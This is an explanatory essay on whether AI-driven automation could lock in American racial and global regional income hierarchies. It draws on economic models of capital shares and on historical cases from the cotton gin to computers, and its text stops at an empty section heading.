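# Could AI gains make existing racial and regional hierarchies permanent?

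## The claim and the five steps it depends on

Most economists who study artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to raise output, though their estimates of how much differ widely. Some economists and philosophers argue that once machines can do nearly all human work, people will earn little by working, and income will go to whoever owns the machines. The families, racial groups and countries that own the most at that point would then stay ahead indefinitely. If they are right, later generations could no longer change the relative positions of white and Black Americans, or of rich and poor countries.

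A hierarchy is a lasting ranking of groups or places by income, wealth and power. Individuals can move a long way up or down without changing it. If a Black family becomes rich or a white family loses everything, the two groups' ranking stays the same.

### Who makes the claim

The fullest economic version of the claim is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that fortunes tend to concentrate from one generation to the next until a war or some other shock breaks them up. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future in which AI and robots can fully replace workers. In that future, "approximately everything" would end up with the people who were richest at the changeover, or with their heirs. Countries would keep roughly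 the relative incomes that their starting stocks of machines and other assets gave them. This prediction depends on governments failing to agree on a steeply progressive global tax on capital.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) made a weaker claim in the same month in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), which concerns only countries. The title recalls the nineteenth century, when incomes in the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. UNDP warns that AI could widen gaps between countries again after decades in which many had narrowed, and one of its key messages is that "Divergence is not inevitable".

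Writers on race and technology also mostly predict that gaps will widen. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of US civil rights groups, concludes in *AI in the Racial Wealth Gap* (2026) that AI will likely enlarge the gap unless governments and companies adopt safeguards. *Frozen in Place*, a personal newsletter essay from May 2026, goes further and argues that AI speeds up the existing American racial hierarchy and "potentially locks it in". The essay offers no data or model to support this. It combines the idea of a "permanent underclass", which the journalist Jasmine Sun had described in *The New York Times* as a common fear in Silicon Valley, with the writer Isabel Wilkerson's account of race in America as a caste system.

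The detailed argument for permanence is about families and countries, while the detailed arguments about race are for something less than permanence. Anyone who says that AI will make racial hierarchy permanent therefore needs separate evidence that the argument for permanence extends to race.

### Persistence, divergence and permanence

People often use these words loosely, but the difference between them determines what evidence would count. Suppose average income is $100,000 a year in group A and $50,000 in group B, a ratio of 2 to 1. The table shows that ratio over time under three assumptions about growth.

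| Case | A's yearly growth | B's yearly growth | Ratio today | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 2% | 2.5% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Divergence | 2% | 1.5% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Permanence | 2% | 2%, and nothing can raise it | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A gap is persistent if it closes, but slowly. If B grows half a percentage point faster than A, it catches up after about 142 years, so nobody alive today would see it happen.

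Divergence means a gap grows. If B's income grows half a percentage point a year slower than A's, A's income reaches four times B's after about 141 years. That is bad for B but not yet permanent, because B's growth could pick up in any later decade.

A gap is permanent if no ordinary process would ever close it, and growth figures alone cannot establish that. If group A is twice as rich as group B and both grow at 2% a year for a century, the ratio stays at 2. But if B then grows at 5% for ten years while A continues at 2%, the ratio falls to about 1.5. Calling the gap permanent requires arguing that B can never have such a decade, which means arguing about wages, investment, war and taxation. A long record of slow closing, like that of the racial gap in the United States, does not settle whether a gap is permanent.

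Lock-in is the related idea that a state of affairs has become permanent, or nearly so, because whatever could have changed it no longer operates. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a paper for the research organisation Forethought, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), finds the term awkward because a society can be stuck even when the people in power could change course but never do. The best definition he knows, from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is that a feature of society locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and is much less uncertain afterwards. By this definition, a racial or regional ranking could lock in even if the size of the gap kept changing.

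### Relative position and living standards

All of this concerns relative position, which can stay fixed while everyone grows richer. In the permanence case above, group B's average income after a century is about $362,000 in today's money, more than seven times its starting level. Even in the divergence case, it reaches about $222,000. Group B would live far better than group A does now, but would still rank below group A at that time.

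Trammell and Patel make a claim about people's relative position, and they allow that wages might be very high in absolute terms in a fully automated economy. The idea of a permanent underclass is harsher because it also predicts poor living standards. In Sun's description, most people would be unemployable and "left to live off welfare scraps". Evidence of unequal ownership does not support that prediction on its own, because a rich enough economy could be very unequal and still provide a comfortable life for people at the bottom.

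Rank still matters in a rich world for at least two reasons. Some goods, such as the best beaches, are in fixed supply and go to whoever can outbid the others. The more important reason is power. Trammell and Patel write that nobody worries much that two firms grow 60 to 80% of America's carrots, but that concentrated ownership of productive assets in general would also concentrate political and military power.

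### Capital, income shares and the Gini coefficient

Capital is everything productive that can be owned, apart from people's own labour, such as machines, buildings, chips, software and firms. In a barber shop, it includes the chairs and scissors. If the shop earns $200,000 in a year after paying for supplies, and $140,000 goes to the barbers and $60,000 to the owner of the shop and its equipment, the labour share is 70% and the capital share is 30%. Economists divide the income of whole countries in the same way. In developed countries, the capital share has historically been between 20 and 40%, though by one measure it has recently reached 44% for US businesses outside farming.

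The economist Paul Krugman wrote in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026) that the share of US national income going to workers was already falling fast before the AI boom. He expects the boom to speed the fall, because data centres need a lot of capital and employ very few people. He thinks this will slow wage growth but probably not cause mass unemployment.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally a population holds something, from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). To calculate it from grouped data, line the groups up from poorest to richest and use

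G = 1 − Σ pᵢ (Sᵢ + Sᵢ₋₁),

where pᵢ is a group's share of the population and Sᵢ is the share of the total held by that group and all the poorer ones together. US shareholding makes a good example. The bottom half of households by wealth own 1% of publicly traded stock, the next 40% own 6%, the next 9% own 39% and the top 1% own 54%. The running totals are 0.01, 0.07, 0.46 and 1, so G = 1 − (0.005 + 0.032 + 0.048 + 0.015), or about 0.90. The true figure is probably higher, since holdings within the top 1% are themselves very unequal.

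The US Gini is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Income is more equal because most of it comes from work, and earnings differ less than wealth does. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative net wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

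Using these figures in an argument about race requires caution because the Gini coefficient measures inequality among individuals or households, not gaps between groups. If every American swapped fortunes with a randomly chosen American, the Gini would not change, but the racial gap would almost disappear.

### The five steps

The economic case for a permanent hierarchy has five steps. For each there is something that would break it.

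1. *Income moves from wages to capital.* As long as machines need workers, piling up more machines makes each worker more valuable and each machine less so, which limits how far the owners can pull ahead. Machines that work without people would remove that limit, and the capital share could rise towards 100%. If some important work still needs people, the opposite could happen, and the labour share might even go up.

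2. *Groups own unequal amounts of capital.* Income from capital ranks races or countries only if they differ in what they own. They do: in 2022 the median white household in the United States had about $285,000 in net wealth and the median Black household about $45,000. If every group owned the same amount per person, the rise of capital would make individuals unequal without ranking the groups. It also matters that so few people own much. A tiny, mostly white class of owners could keep the white average far ahead while most white households fell behind along with most Black ones.

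3. *The routes by which people caught up close.* People have risen by earning wages and saving part of them, or by moving to places where the same work pays more. Poor countries have risen through catch-up growth, importing existing technology and putting underused workers to work with it. Each of these depends on somebody wanting to buy labour. A country with oil or another scarce resource might keep a route of its own, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income.

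4. *The events that reset fortunes stop.* Wars have destroyed fortunes, heirs have squandered them and new firms have overtaken old ones. Trammell and Patel suggest that AI could bring a more stable world, that family trusts could stop heirs from spending, and that founders will no longer make new fortunes once AI does the founding. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins and then settles. If the upheavals continue, no lead is safe for ever.

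5. *Redistribution fails.* Governments could tax owners and pay everyone else, or give everyone a stake in the assets. Trammell and Patel think this becomes easier in one respect, since the state would no longer need to leave people large rewards for hard work. It also becomes harder, since owners can move new investment abroad much faster than workers emigrate. Payments from rich countries to poor ones would be harder still to secure. A tax that worked would cap the gap even if everything else in the argument held.

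The hierarchies would be permanent only if all five steps hold, because the failure of any one would leave a way for the gap to close. The steps are not independent, though, so multiplying their separate probabilities would be a mistake. Machines that replace all labour would both shift income to owners and close the routes upward, so those two steps largely hold or fail together, and ownership is already unequal. For someone who expects full replacement of labour, the main disagreement is over whether fortunes will still be disrupted from time to time and whether governments can redistribute.

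Widening these gaps requires much less than making them permanent. Krugman's argument requires only that income shift towards capital and that some people own far more capital than others. UNDP's requires that richer countries adopt AI sooner and cope better with the disruption. The Leadership Conference relies on neither argument. It is concerned that software trained on records of past discrimination, and used to screen applicants for homes, loans and jobs, would narrow the ways Black families build wealth today, even without a great advance in automation.

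Other arguments for permanence do not depend on these steps. Ajunwa (2024), writing on AI and Afrofuturism, recalls that the legal scholar Derrick Bell called racism in the United States "likely permanent" in 1992, long before anyone could have attributed it to AI. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian (2023), in *AI Empire*, trace the global order around AI to colonialism and white supremacy, and argue that any attempt to reform AI from within that order must fail. Evidence about labour shares would neither confirm nor refute these arguments, because they are mainly about power and only secondarily about income.

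The economic argument, by contrast, depends heavily on full automation, which has not happened. Full automation means that machines can do every economically valuable task without people. Trammell and Patel use a slightly weaker version, in which every good or service has a machine-made form or a close substitute and capital is abundant, so some people may still choose to work. In late 2026 AI systems complete many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but people still do most of the world's work, and much of it is physical. Trammell and Patel don't predict when full automation will arrive, but they cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined forecast put machines capable of all human work just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058. The researchers answered in 2023, before most of the recent progress, so their dates deserve little weight now.

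## What earlier technologies did to racial and regional rankings

No economy has automated all of its work, so nobody can fully test the argument for a permanent hierarchy against history. But several earlier technologies changed the relative positions of racial groups or countries, and economic historians have measured some of those changes closely. Their findings help separate the effects of a technology from the effects of the laws and opportunities people had when it arrived.

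### The cotton gin and American slavery

Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin in March 1794. It pulled the seeds out of raw cotton, a slow job by hand. According to the US National Archives, this labour-saving machine increased the demand for enslaved labour, because growing cotton became so profitable that planters wanted more land and more people to plant and pick it. The Archives' Prologue Magazine reports that output of raw cotton doubled every decade after 1800. By mid-century the United States grew three-quarters of the world's supply.

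The enslaved population also grew. The figures for 1790 and 1810 come from Prologue Magazine and the later ones from the American Social History Project's *Background Information on Slavery in the U.S.*

| Year | Enslaved people in the US | Yearly growth since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 697,624 | |
| 1810 | 1,191,362 | 2.7% |
| 1820 | 1,538,022 | 2.6% |
| 1840 | 2,487,355 | 2.4% |
| 1860 | 3,953,760 | 2.3% |

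These totals do not isolate the gin's effect. Growth was fastest at the start, when ships were still bringing people from Africa, and nearly all of it came from births after Congress closed that trade in 1808. Cotton's influence is clearer in where enslaved people lived and what buyers paid for them. Engerman, Sutch and Wright's chapter *Slavery*, in *Historical Statistics of the United States*, shows that Mississippi's enslaved population grew roughly 25-fold, from about 17,000 in 1810 to about 437,000 in 1860, while Virginia's grew by only a quarter. Enslavers forced about a million people to move west between 1790 and 1860. The price of an enslaved person roughly doubled between 1795 and 1805, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Technology, Cotton, and Slaves*. By the eve of the Civil War, a "prime field hand" cost about $1,500, the highest price on record.

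Normally workers gain when a machine makes their labour more valuable, because employers compete for them and wages rise. Enslaved people could not sell their labour, so competition among planters raised the price of buying them instead, and owners kept the gain. Over time that gain went to a smaller share of southern white families, as the proportion who owned slaves fell from 36% in 1830 to 25% in 1860.

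Enslaved people had fewer ways to become free as cotton spread. The free share of the Black population fell from 13.2% in 1820 to 11.0% in 1860. After Nat Turner's rebellion in 1831, nearly every southern state required owners to get approval from a court or the legislature before freeing slaves, and by the 1850s Texas, Mississippi and Georgia had banned owners from freeing them at all. The 1860 census counted 3,018 people freed by their owners, out of an enslaved population of almost four million.

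The Civil War and the Thirteenth Amendment, rather than market forces, ended slavery in the United States. Only a few years earlier, buyers were paying record prices for people they expected to own for decades, which suggests that they saw no end coming. Elsewhere in the Americas, too, slavery ended through revolt, as in Haiti, or through legislation, as in the British colonies, where Parliament compensated the owners. Emancipation in the United States changed freed people's legal status but left the ownership of almost all other property unchanged. Freed people received neither land nor compensation on any large scale, so most Black southerners in 1865 had no capital, land or formal education, as Collins (2020) notes in *The Great Migration of Black Americans from the US South*.

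### Mechanised spinning and the gap between countries

British spinning machines, such as the mule of 1779, cut the cost of yarn so far that India's hand spinners and weavers lost first their export markets and then much of their home market. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that India made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and less than 2% in 1900. Part of that fall reflects the growth of factories elsewhere. Historians disagree about how much of the decline to blame on the machines, British trade policy or the break-up of the Mughal empire, which began before the machines arrived.

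Britain ruled most of India for much of this period, so no Indian government could use tariffs to protect local producers while they learned to use the new equipment. Indian mills still grew from the 1850s, and they won back much of the home market between the world wars, after the colonial government raised tariffs on imported cloth. By then average income in Britain was several times India's.

India's experience was part of the nineteenth-century Great Divergence, to which UNDP compares AI. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) put average income in the countries they class as Western at 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. On these figures, UNDP overstates how equal regions were at the start when it describes a world with "almost no income gap" between them in 1800.

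Comin and Mestieri's study is the most systematic attempt to link this widening to technology. They collected data on 25 technologies invented over two centuries, from spindles to the internet, in 139 countries, and estimated two quantities for each technology in each country. The *adoption lag* is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in the country. The *intensity of use* is how much the country uses it once it has spread, after allowing for the fact that richer people buy more of everything. They estimated both by plotting each technology's use over time. The curves have much the same shape in every country. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means people use less of it.

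A few of their estimates show the pattern. The last column gives use in the average country as a percentage of the Western average.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Intensity of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 years | 71% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
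| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones. A technology invented in 1820 took about 42 years longer to reach non-Western countries than Western ones, but by the 1980s the difference was only three or four years. Over the same period, the gap in how intensively countries use new technologies widened. Non-Western countries used an 1820 technology about 55% as intensively as Western ones, and that figure fell by roughly 0.5% for each year later that a technology was invented.

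To turn these estimates into incomes, Comin and Mestieri put them into a growth model. Once growth has settled down, the ratio of Western to non-Western income in the model is

R = exp(g × D + I / 0.7),

where g is the yearly growth rate of the best available technology, D is the difference in adoption lags in years, and I is the difference in the logarithm of intensity. The values for 1820 are g = 0.002, D = 42.5 and I = 0.6, which give a ratio of about 2.5. When technology advanced by only 0.2% a year, arriving 42 years late cost a country about 8% of its income. After the Industrial Revolution technology advanced by about 2% a year, and the same delay would more than double the income gap. Falling behind became much more expensive because the leaders were moving faster.

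In Comin and Mestieri's full simulation, the income gap grows by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000. The actual factor was 3.9, so differences in technology use account for about 75% of the divergence. (The 80% estimate in their earlier working paper is still cited.) In the model, the late arrival of technologies explains about half of the nineteenth-century widening, and less intensive use explains why the gap kept growing in the twentieth century. If intensity of use had stayed at its pre-industrial level, relative incomes in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

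"Accounts for" does not mean "caused" here. Intensity of use reflects anything that keeps people in a country from using a technology, including taxes, bad roads, scarce credit and powerful groups that would lose from its spread. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity diverged. The trend is also weak. Cars show a wider gap than the internet, though they are a century older, and the year of invention explains only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West.

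Comin suggests in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence* that knowledge explains the widening gap between rich and poor countries. People learn to use a technology by working with the one that came before it, so countries that adopted early keep gaining skills that help them with the next invention. He points out that political institutions in rich and poor countries have become more alike over the past century, so they don't explain a widening gap well. If he is right, leapfrogging, in which a country skips a stage as many did by adopting mobile phones without landlines, will remain rare. Cheap and rapid access to a new technology would do little by itself to close an income gap.

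### The mechanical cotton picker and the move north

In April 1948, International Harvester began commercial production of a mechanical cotton picker. Within about two decades, hand picking had almost disappeared from the American South, and millions of workers, many of them Black, had left the fields. Few events in American history have come closer to the sudden automation of a racial group's main occupation, yet the national earnings gap between Black and white workers narrowed over the same decades.

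Economists disagree about whether the machines drove workers out or replaced workers who were already leaving. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79% of the decline in hand picking to higher factory wages and 21% to cheaper machines. Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, also argued that the workers left first. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, rebuilt the data for 12 states from 1949 to 1964 and reached the opposite conclusion. They pointed out that pay for picking fell by 31% after inflation. It should have risen if factories were drawing pickers away faster than farmers stopped needing them.

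Grove and Heinicke estimate that falling machine costs account for half or more of the decline in hand picking, and higher wages outside farming for 26% at most. Government policy also contributed. In four of those years, a federal programme paid farmers to take land out of cotton, and hand picking fell more than one and a half times as fast as usual. The estimates are sensitive to how rising crop yields are treated. When Grove and Heinicke adopted Peterson and Kislev's assumption that yields affect only the supply of labour, cheaper machines explained 10% of the decline. Still, picking pay fell, which would be unlikely if workers had mainly left for something better.

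Migration also encouraged mechanisation. Hornbeck and Naidu (2012) studied the Mississippi flood of 1927, which permanently pushed Black workers out of the flooded counties. Landowners there then mechanised much more than landowners in similar nearby counties that had not flooded. Before the flood, one reason not to buy machines had been that workers were cheap and could not easily leave.

The share of Black Americans living in the South fell from nearly 90% in 1910 to 76% in 1940 and 51% in 1970, according to Yang. Collins and a co-author followed individual men from the 1910 census to the 1930 census and found that those who moved north earned far more than similar men who stayed, including their own brothers. The ratio of Black to white earnings rose slightly over those two decades, and they concluded that it might have fallen without the migration.

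The gains had limits. In 1950, southern-born Black men in their forties had about 67% of the income of white men born outside the South. Northern employers kept Black workers out of many jobs, and landlords and sellers kept them out of many neighbourhoods. Compared with men who stayed behind, migrants were more likely to go to prison, and those who reached 65 were about 10 percentage points less likely to live to 75. Workers who were displaced by the picker and did not move often did badly. Federal and state governments helped pay for mechanisation but gave the displaced workers almost nothing.

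The machine also changed politics. Grove and Heinicke cite Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie, who argue that southern landowners blocked the growth of the federal welfare state until mechanisation ended their need for cheap field labour. Collins suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that the migration helped the civil rights movement because Black Americans could be more politically active outside the South. The machine may therefore have weakened the interests that had kept Black workers poor, even though it destroyed jobs.

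### Computers and the Black-white wage gap

The racial wage gap among men stopped narrowing around 1980, even though surveys showed racial prejudice declining and gaps in skills were shrinking. *Task-Based Discrimination* (Hurst, Rubinstein and Shimizu, 2024) tries to explain why. It describes each occupation as a combination of *abstract*, *contact*, *routine* and *manual* tasks. Engineers do a lot of abstract work, and sales staff do a lot of contact work, which means dealing with colleagues and customers.

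In simplified form, the model gives the logarithm of a man's wage as

- for a white man: A + Σ βₖ τₖ φₖ
- for a Black man: A + B + Σ βₖ τₖ (φₖ + ηₖ + δₖ)

Here βₖ is the market price of task k, τₖ is how much of it the job requires, and φₖ is the man's ability at it. The two extra terms in the second line are barriers, and both are usually negative. ηₖ is the average gap in skills, which Hurst and his co-authors attribute to past and present discrimination, and δₖ is any underpayment for the same skill. B covers barriers that apply in every job. Another barrier, such as an employer's refusal to hire Black men or hostility from customers, keeps men out of certain jobs without lowering their pay once they are in.

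The barriers multiply the price of the task, so a price change that has nothing to do with race can widen the racial pay gap, even if prejudice and skills stay the same. Suppose skill gaps and underpayment together equal −0.2 for abstract work, in a job where τ is 1. In 1980 the estimated price of abstract tasks was 0.75, so the barrier lowered a Black man's pay by about 14%. By 2018 the price had risen to 1.02, and the same barrier lowered his pay by about 18%.

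Hurst and colleagues could not observe the barriers directly, so they inferred them from employment and earnings. If Black men were rarer than equally educated white men in jobs that relied heavily on a task, they inferred that the total barrier to that task was high. If Black men in those jobs also earned less from the task than white men, after adjusting for the fact that only unusually able men overcome the barrier, they attributed part of the barrier to skills or pay. They found that the barrier to contact work was almost entirely exclusion and had nearly vanished by 2018. The barrier to abstract work fell before 1980 and then barely changed. About half of it reflected differences in skill.

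In 1980, employed Black men earned roughly 80% of what white men with similar schooling did, a gap of about 23 log points. (For small gaps, a log point is close to 1%.) From 1980 to 2018, changes in pay for different tasks widened the gap by 7.0 log points, almost entirely because abstract work paid more. Falling barriers narrowed it by 5.4, offsetting most of that increase. Black men lost ground from the pay changes mostly because fewer of them held the jobs whose pay was rising, and partly because those who did gained less.

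A simpler calculation from census data, without the full model, put the widening at about 5 log points, so the result does not depend heavily on the model's structure. But the result measures the effect of rising pay for abstract work, not of computers themselves. Economists often credit computers with much of that rise, but the model takes it as given. The wage figures also leave out men without jobs. Chicago Booth, Hurst's business school, reports that Black men as a whole have lost ground since 1980.

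### Laws and industries that narrowed gaps

The same wage gap nearly halved between 1960 and 1980, from about 40 log points. Pay for different kinds of task rose roughly in parallel during those years, and Hurst and colleagues estimate that falling racial barriers produced the whole improvement. About half of it came from changes that helped Black men in every kind of job, which fits laws better than any particular technology.

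The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment. Two years later Congress extended the federal minimum wage to farms, restaurants, nursing homes and other services that earlier law had left out, where nearly a third of Black workers were employed. In *Minimum Wages and Racial Inequality* (2021), Ellora Derenoncourt and Claire Montialoux compared these industries with those the law already covered. They found that earnings in the newly covered industries rose sharply after the change took effect in 1967, almost twice as much for Black workers as for white workers, with no significant loss of jobs among Black workers. They credit the extension with more than 20% of the fall in the racial earnings gap in that period.

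The clearest narrowing of income gaps between countries came from industrialisation in East Asia. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that average income in South Korea was about a ninth of the American level in 1960 and about half of it by 2000. South Korean factories hired workers from the countryside, used machinery and designs that already existed abroad, and sold to richer countries. Japan had begun its own rise earlier, but Comin and Mestieri's comparison doesn't count it as a poor country that caught up, because they use Maddison's list of "Western" countries, which includes Japan from the start.

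For most of the twentieth century such successes were exceptions. Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You found in *Converging to Convergence* (2021) that this began to change around 1990, and that since about 2000 poorer countries have on average grown faster than richer ones, partly because growth in the rich countries slowed. In Comin and Mestieri's simulation, by contrast, growth outside the West was still 0.6 percentage points a year slower than in the West in 2000 and would draw level only around 2100. Their model also assumes that intensity of use stopped changing after 1983. Putting the 1983 values into the formula above gives an income ratio that settles permanently at about 8 to 1. That permanent gap comes from the assumption, and the faster growth of poor countries since 2000 is a reason to doubt it.

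### Why some gaps widened and others closed

A technology's effect on demand for labour does not reliably predict its effect on racial rankings. The cotton gin raised demand for Black workers but strengthened the racial hierarchy. The mechanical cotton picker destroyed much of that demand, yet the earnings gap narrowed. The outcomes depended on whether workers could leave and whether employers elsewhere wanted to hire them. In 1850 an enslaved cotton worker in Mississippi had no legal way to take a job in Chicago, but a century later a Black farm worker could move there, and the city's factories were hiring.

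Control over law and policy also mattered. South Korea's government could choose which industries to support and how, while nineteenth-century India had no government of its own to do so. Black Americans gained most quickly when federal law changed in their favour. Their wage progress stalled after 1980, when there was no comparable change in the law and pay was rising in jobs that few of them held.

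None of these gaps has proved permanent in the strict sense. Slavery looked secure to people buying slaves in 1859, but it was abolished by the end of 1865. The racial wage gap among employed men shrank by nearly one log point a year between 1960 and 1980, and at that pace it would have closed in the early 2000s. But White Americans have had higher average incomes than Black Americans throughout the spread of the cotton gin, the mechanical cotton picker and the computer. A few countries have changed places in the income rankings, but most that were poor in 1820 are still poorer than the West.

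This record is only partly reassuring, because nearly every narrowing of the gaps depended on demand for the labour of the people who were behind. Northern factories hired southern migrants, the minimum wage raised the pay of people who already had jobs, and East Asian exporters needed workers. Emancipation, the main exception, took a war and left the freed people with almost no property. Full automation would remove the most common ways of catching up, leaving politics and the ownership of capital.

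## How automation moves income from wages to owners

Machines have replaced workers for two centuries, yet most income in rich countries still comes from work. The argument that AI could make existing hierarchies permanent begins with the prediction that AI will change this. Whether it does depends largely on how easily machines can replace people.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace workers with equipment. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5% more, it is 0.5.

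The standard formula for an economy with a constant elasticity is

Y = (aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ)^(1/r),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. The elasticity is 1/(1 − r), so r = −1 gives 0.5 and r = 0.5 gives 2. If firms pay for each machine and each hour of work what the last one added to output, the capital share is

aKʳ / (aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ).

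Take a = 0.3 and one unit of labour, and let capital per worker rise from 1 to 4 and then to 100.

| Capital per worker | Capital share, elasticity 0.5 | Wage, elasticity 0.5 | Capital share, elasticity 2 | Wage, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.70 | 30% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 10% | 1.17 | 46% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.4% | 1.42 | 81% | 2.59 |

When the elasticity is 0.5, there are soon too few people to work the extra machines. Quadrupling the number of machines cuts the income from each one to about a tenth of its original level, so the owners' total income falls by more than half. When the elasticity is 2, the same quadrupling cuts the income from each machine only to about two-thirds of its original level, and the owners' total income more than doubles. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the capital share stays at 30% however many machines there are.

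Wages rise in both cases. With 100 units of capital per worker, they are higher when machines substitute easily for people, because output is much larger. But between the first row and the last, the wage rises less than fourfold while the owners' income rises 37-fold, so a worker with no capital would be better off than before but much further behind the owners.

### Why Piketty could be wrong about the past and right about the future

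Piketty's theory of inequality holds only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1. He argues that rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings, so their capital grows faster than everyone else's. If the elasticity is below 1, this process corrects itself, and Trammell and Patel believe it has done so until now.

In 2019, Knoblach and colleagues reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found that capital does not substitute easily for labour in the US economy. Oberfield and Raval reached the same conclusion from data on individual firms, estimating an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 to 0.7 in manufacturing. Among countries at the same level of technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, as expected if the elasticity is below 1.

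Trammell and Patel also cite evidence from the kinds of things people invent. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and 1,000 robots that can each do a worker's job. Making the robots 1% more efficient is like adding ten robots, while making the workers 1% more efficient is like adding one worker, so inventors would concentrate on improving machines. In fact most innovation saves labour, which suggests that firms are short of labour. If machines could already sustain growth without people, each improvement in technology could also permanently raise the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

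Piketty defends the opposite view by pointing out that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than before or since, yet their capital shares dipped then. With an elasticity below 1, scarcer capital should have earned a larger share. Trammell and Patel reply that both governments regulated capital unusually tightly in those years. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the capital stock and the capital share did move in opposite directions once he excluded housing and properly accounted for depreciation and changing prices. Most of the evidence supports Trammell and Patel.

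Past estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour all come from machines that needed people. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, but a robot that can swing a hammer does not need a person to use it. Trammell and Patel therefore expect capital's share of income to rise towards 100% once machines can do every job. The past estimates are not evidence against this prediction, but they do mean that full automation would be a sharper break with history than Piketty's own account implies.

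### Tools, partial automation and full automation

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, work out where the labour share would end up at different stages of AI. They divide production into physical equipment, including robots and computer hardware, and the thinking that directs it, which people or AI software can do. Production requires both, as a truck needs a driver, and neither can replace the other. Income goes to the owners of equipment, to workers and to the owners of AI software.

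| Case | What AI can do | Labour share in the long run | AI software's share in the long run | Equipment's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Helps people, who remain necessary for every task | Settles above zero | Falls to zero | Settles below 100% |
| Partial automation | Does some essential tasks alone | Settles above zero | Falls to zero | Settles below 100% |
| Full automation | Does every essential task alone | Falls to zero | Falls to zero | Rises to 100% |

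The first two cases have the same long-run outcome because human work is the scarce input in both. AI gets cheaper and more plentiful, but output cannot grow without the tasks that only people can do, so a growing share of income goes to those tasks. Economists call this the Baumol effect. With partial automation, output grows much more along the way, and the owners of AI may take a large share of income for a long time before their share shrinks.

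Under full automation, hardware is the scarce input, because software can be copied onto any suitable machine almost at once, while robots and data centres take time and materials to build. Hardware owners therefore win in the long run, and companies that make AI models lose their share of income unless they also own hardware. During the transition, however, these companies' share may soar. Because few people own them, Growiec and colleagues expect inequality to temporarily exceed its long-run level. They add that manual workers might do better than office workers for a while if robots lag behind software.

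The results describe the very long run, when AI has become almost unlimited relative to human work. The labour share survives if people are still necessary for even a small part of essential work, but vanishes if they are necessary for none. The model doesn't specify how long this takes, and AI owners could take a large and growing share of income for longer than a working life before wages recover.

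### Automation against investment

The cliff assumes that the essential human tasks stay fixed. Bond and Kremens (2024), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, consider an economy in which machines gradually take over every task, with a few always remaining at any given date. Even then, they find, labour does not necessarily lose its whole share of income. All income eventually goes to owners only if

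θ / (1 − σ) > A − δ − ρ.

Here θ is the speed of automation, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Bond and Kremens assume is below 1. On the right, A is the yearly output of a unit of capital when machines do everything, δ is depreciation, and ρ is the return people require to save instead of spend. The right-hand side therefore measures how quickly people want to accumulate capital.

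Adding machines raises wages by making the remaining human tasks scarcer and more valuable, while automation lowers wages by pushing workers into fewer and fewer of those tasks. If investment is quick relative to automation, the first effect keeps up with the second and labour's share of income settles above zero. Otherwise, owners' income outgrows wages without limit.

Bond and Kremens then use American figures from 2019. Capital earned 40.3% of income and was worth 3.63 years of output, so a unit of capital earned about 11.1% a year, which they treat as the lowest plausible value for A. Subtracting depreciation of 4.3% and a required return of 2% leaves 4.8%. With an elasticity of 0.5, automation would have to take over at least 2.4% of the remaining human tasks each year for owners to end up with everything. They estimate the actual speed at about 0.9%. At that speed, machines take over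 half of the remaining human tasks every 77 years, compared with every 29 years at 2.4%.

Workers' share of income could settle above zero and still be very low. Bond and Kremens put the lowest level consistent with their figures between 8.5 and 18%, compared with about 60% in 2019. They call their calibration "highly speculative", and it is based on data from decades when AI did very little of the automating.

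However, workers do not become poorer in absolute terms in either outcome, because their consumption keeps growing while their working hours shrink towards zero. Up to the threshold, faster automation even speeds up that growth. Beyond it, the gap between owners and workers keeps widening.

### Higher returns on wealth

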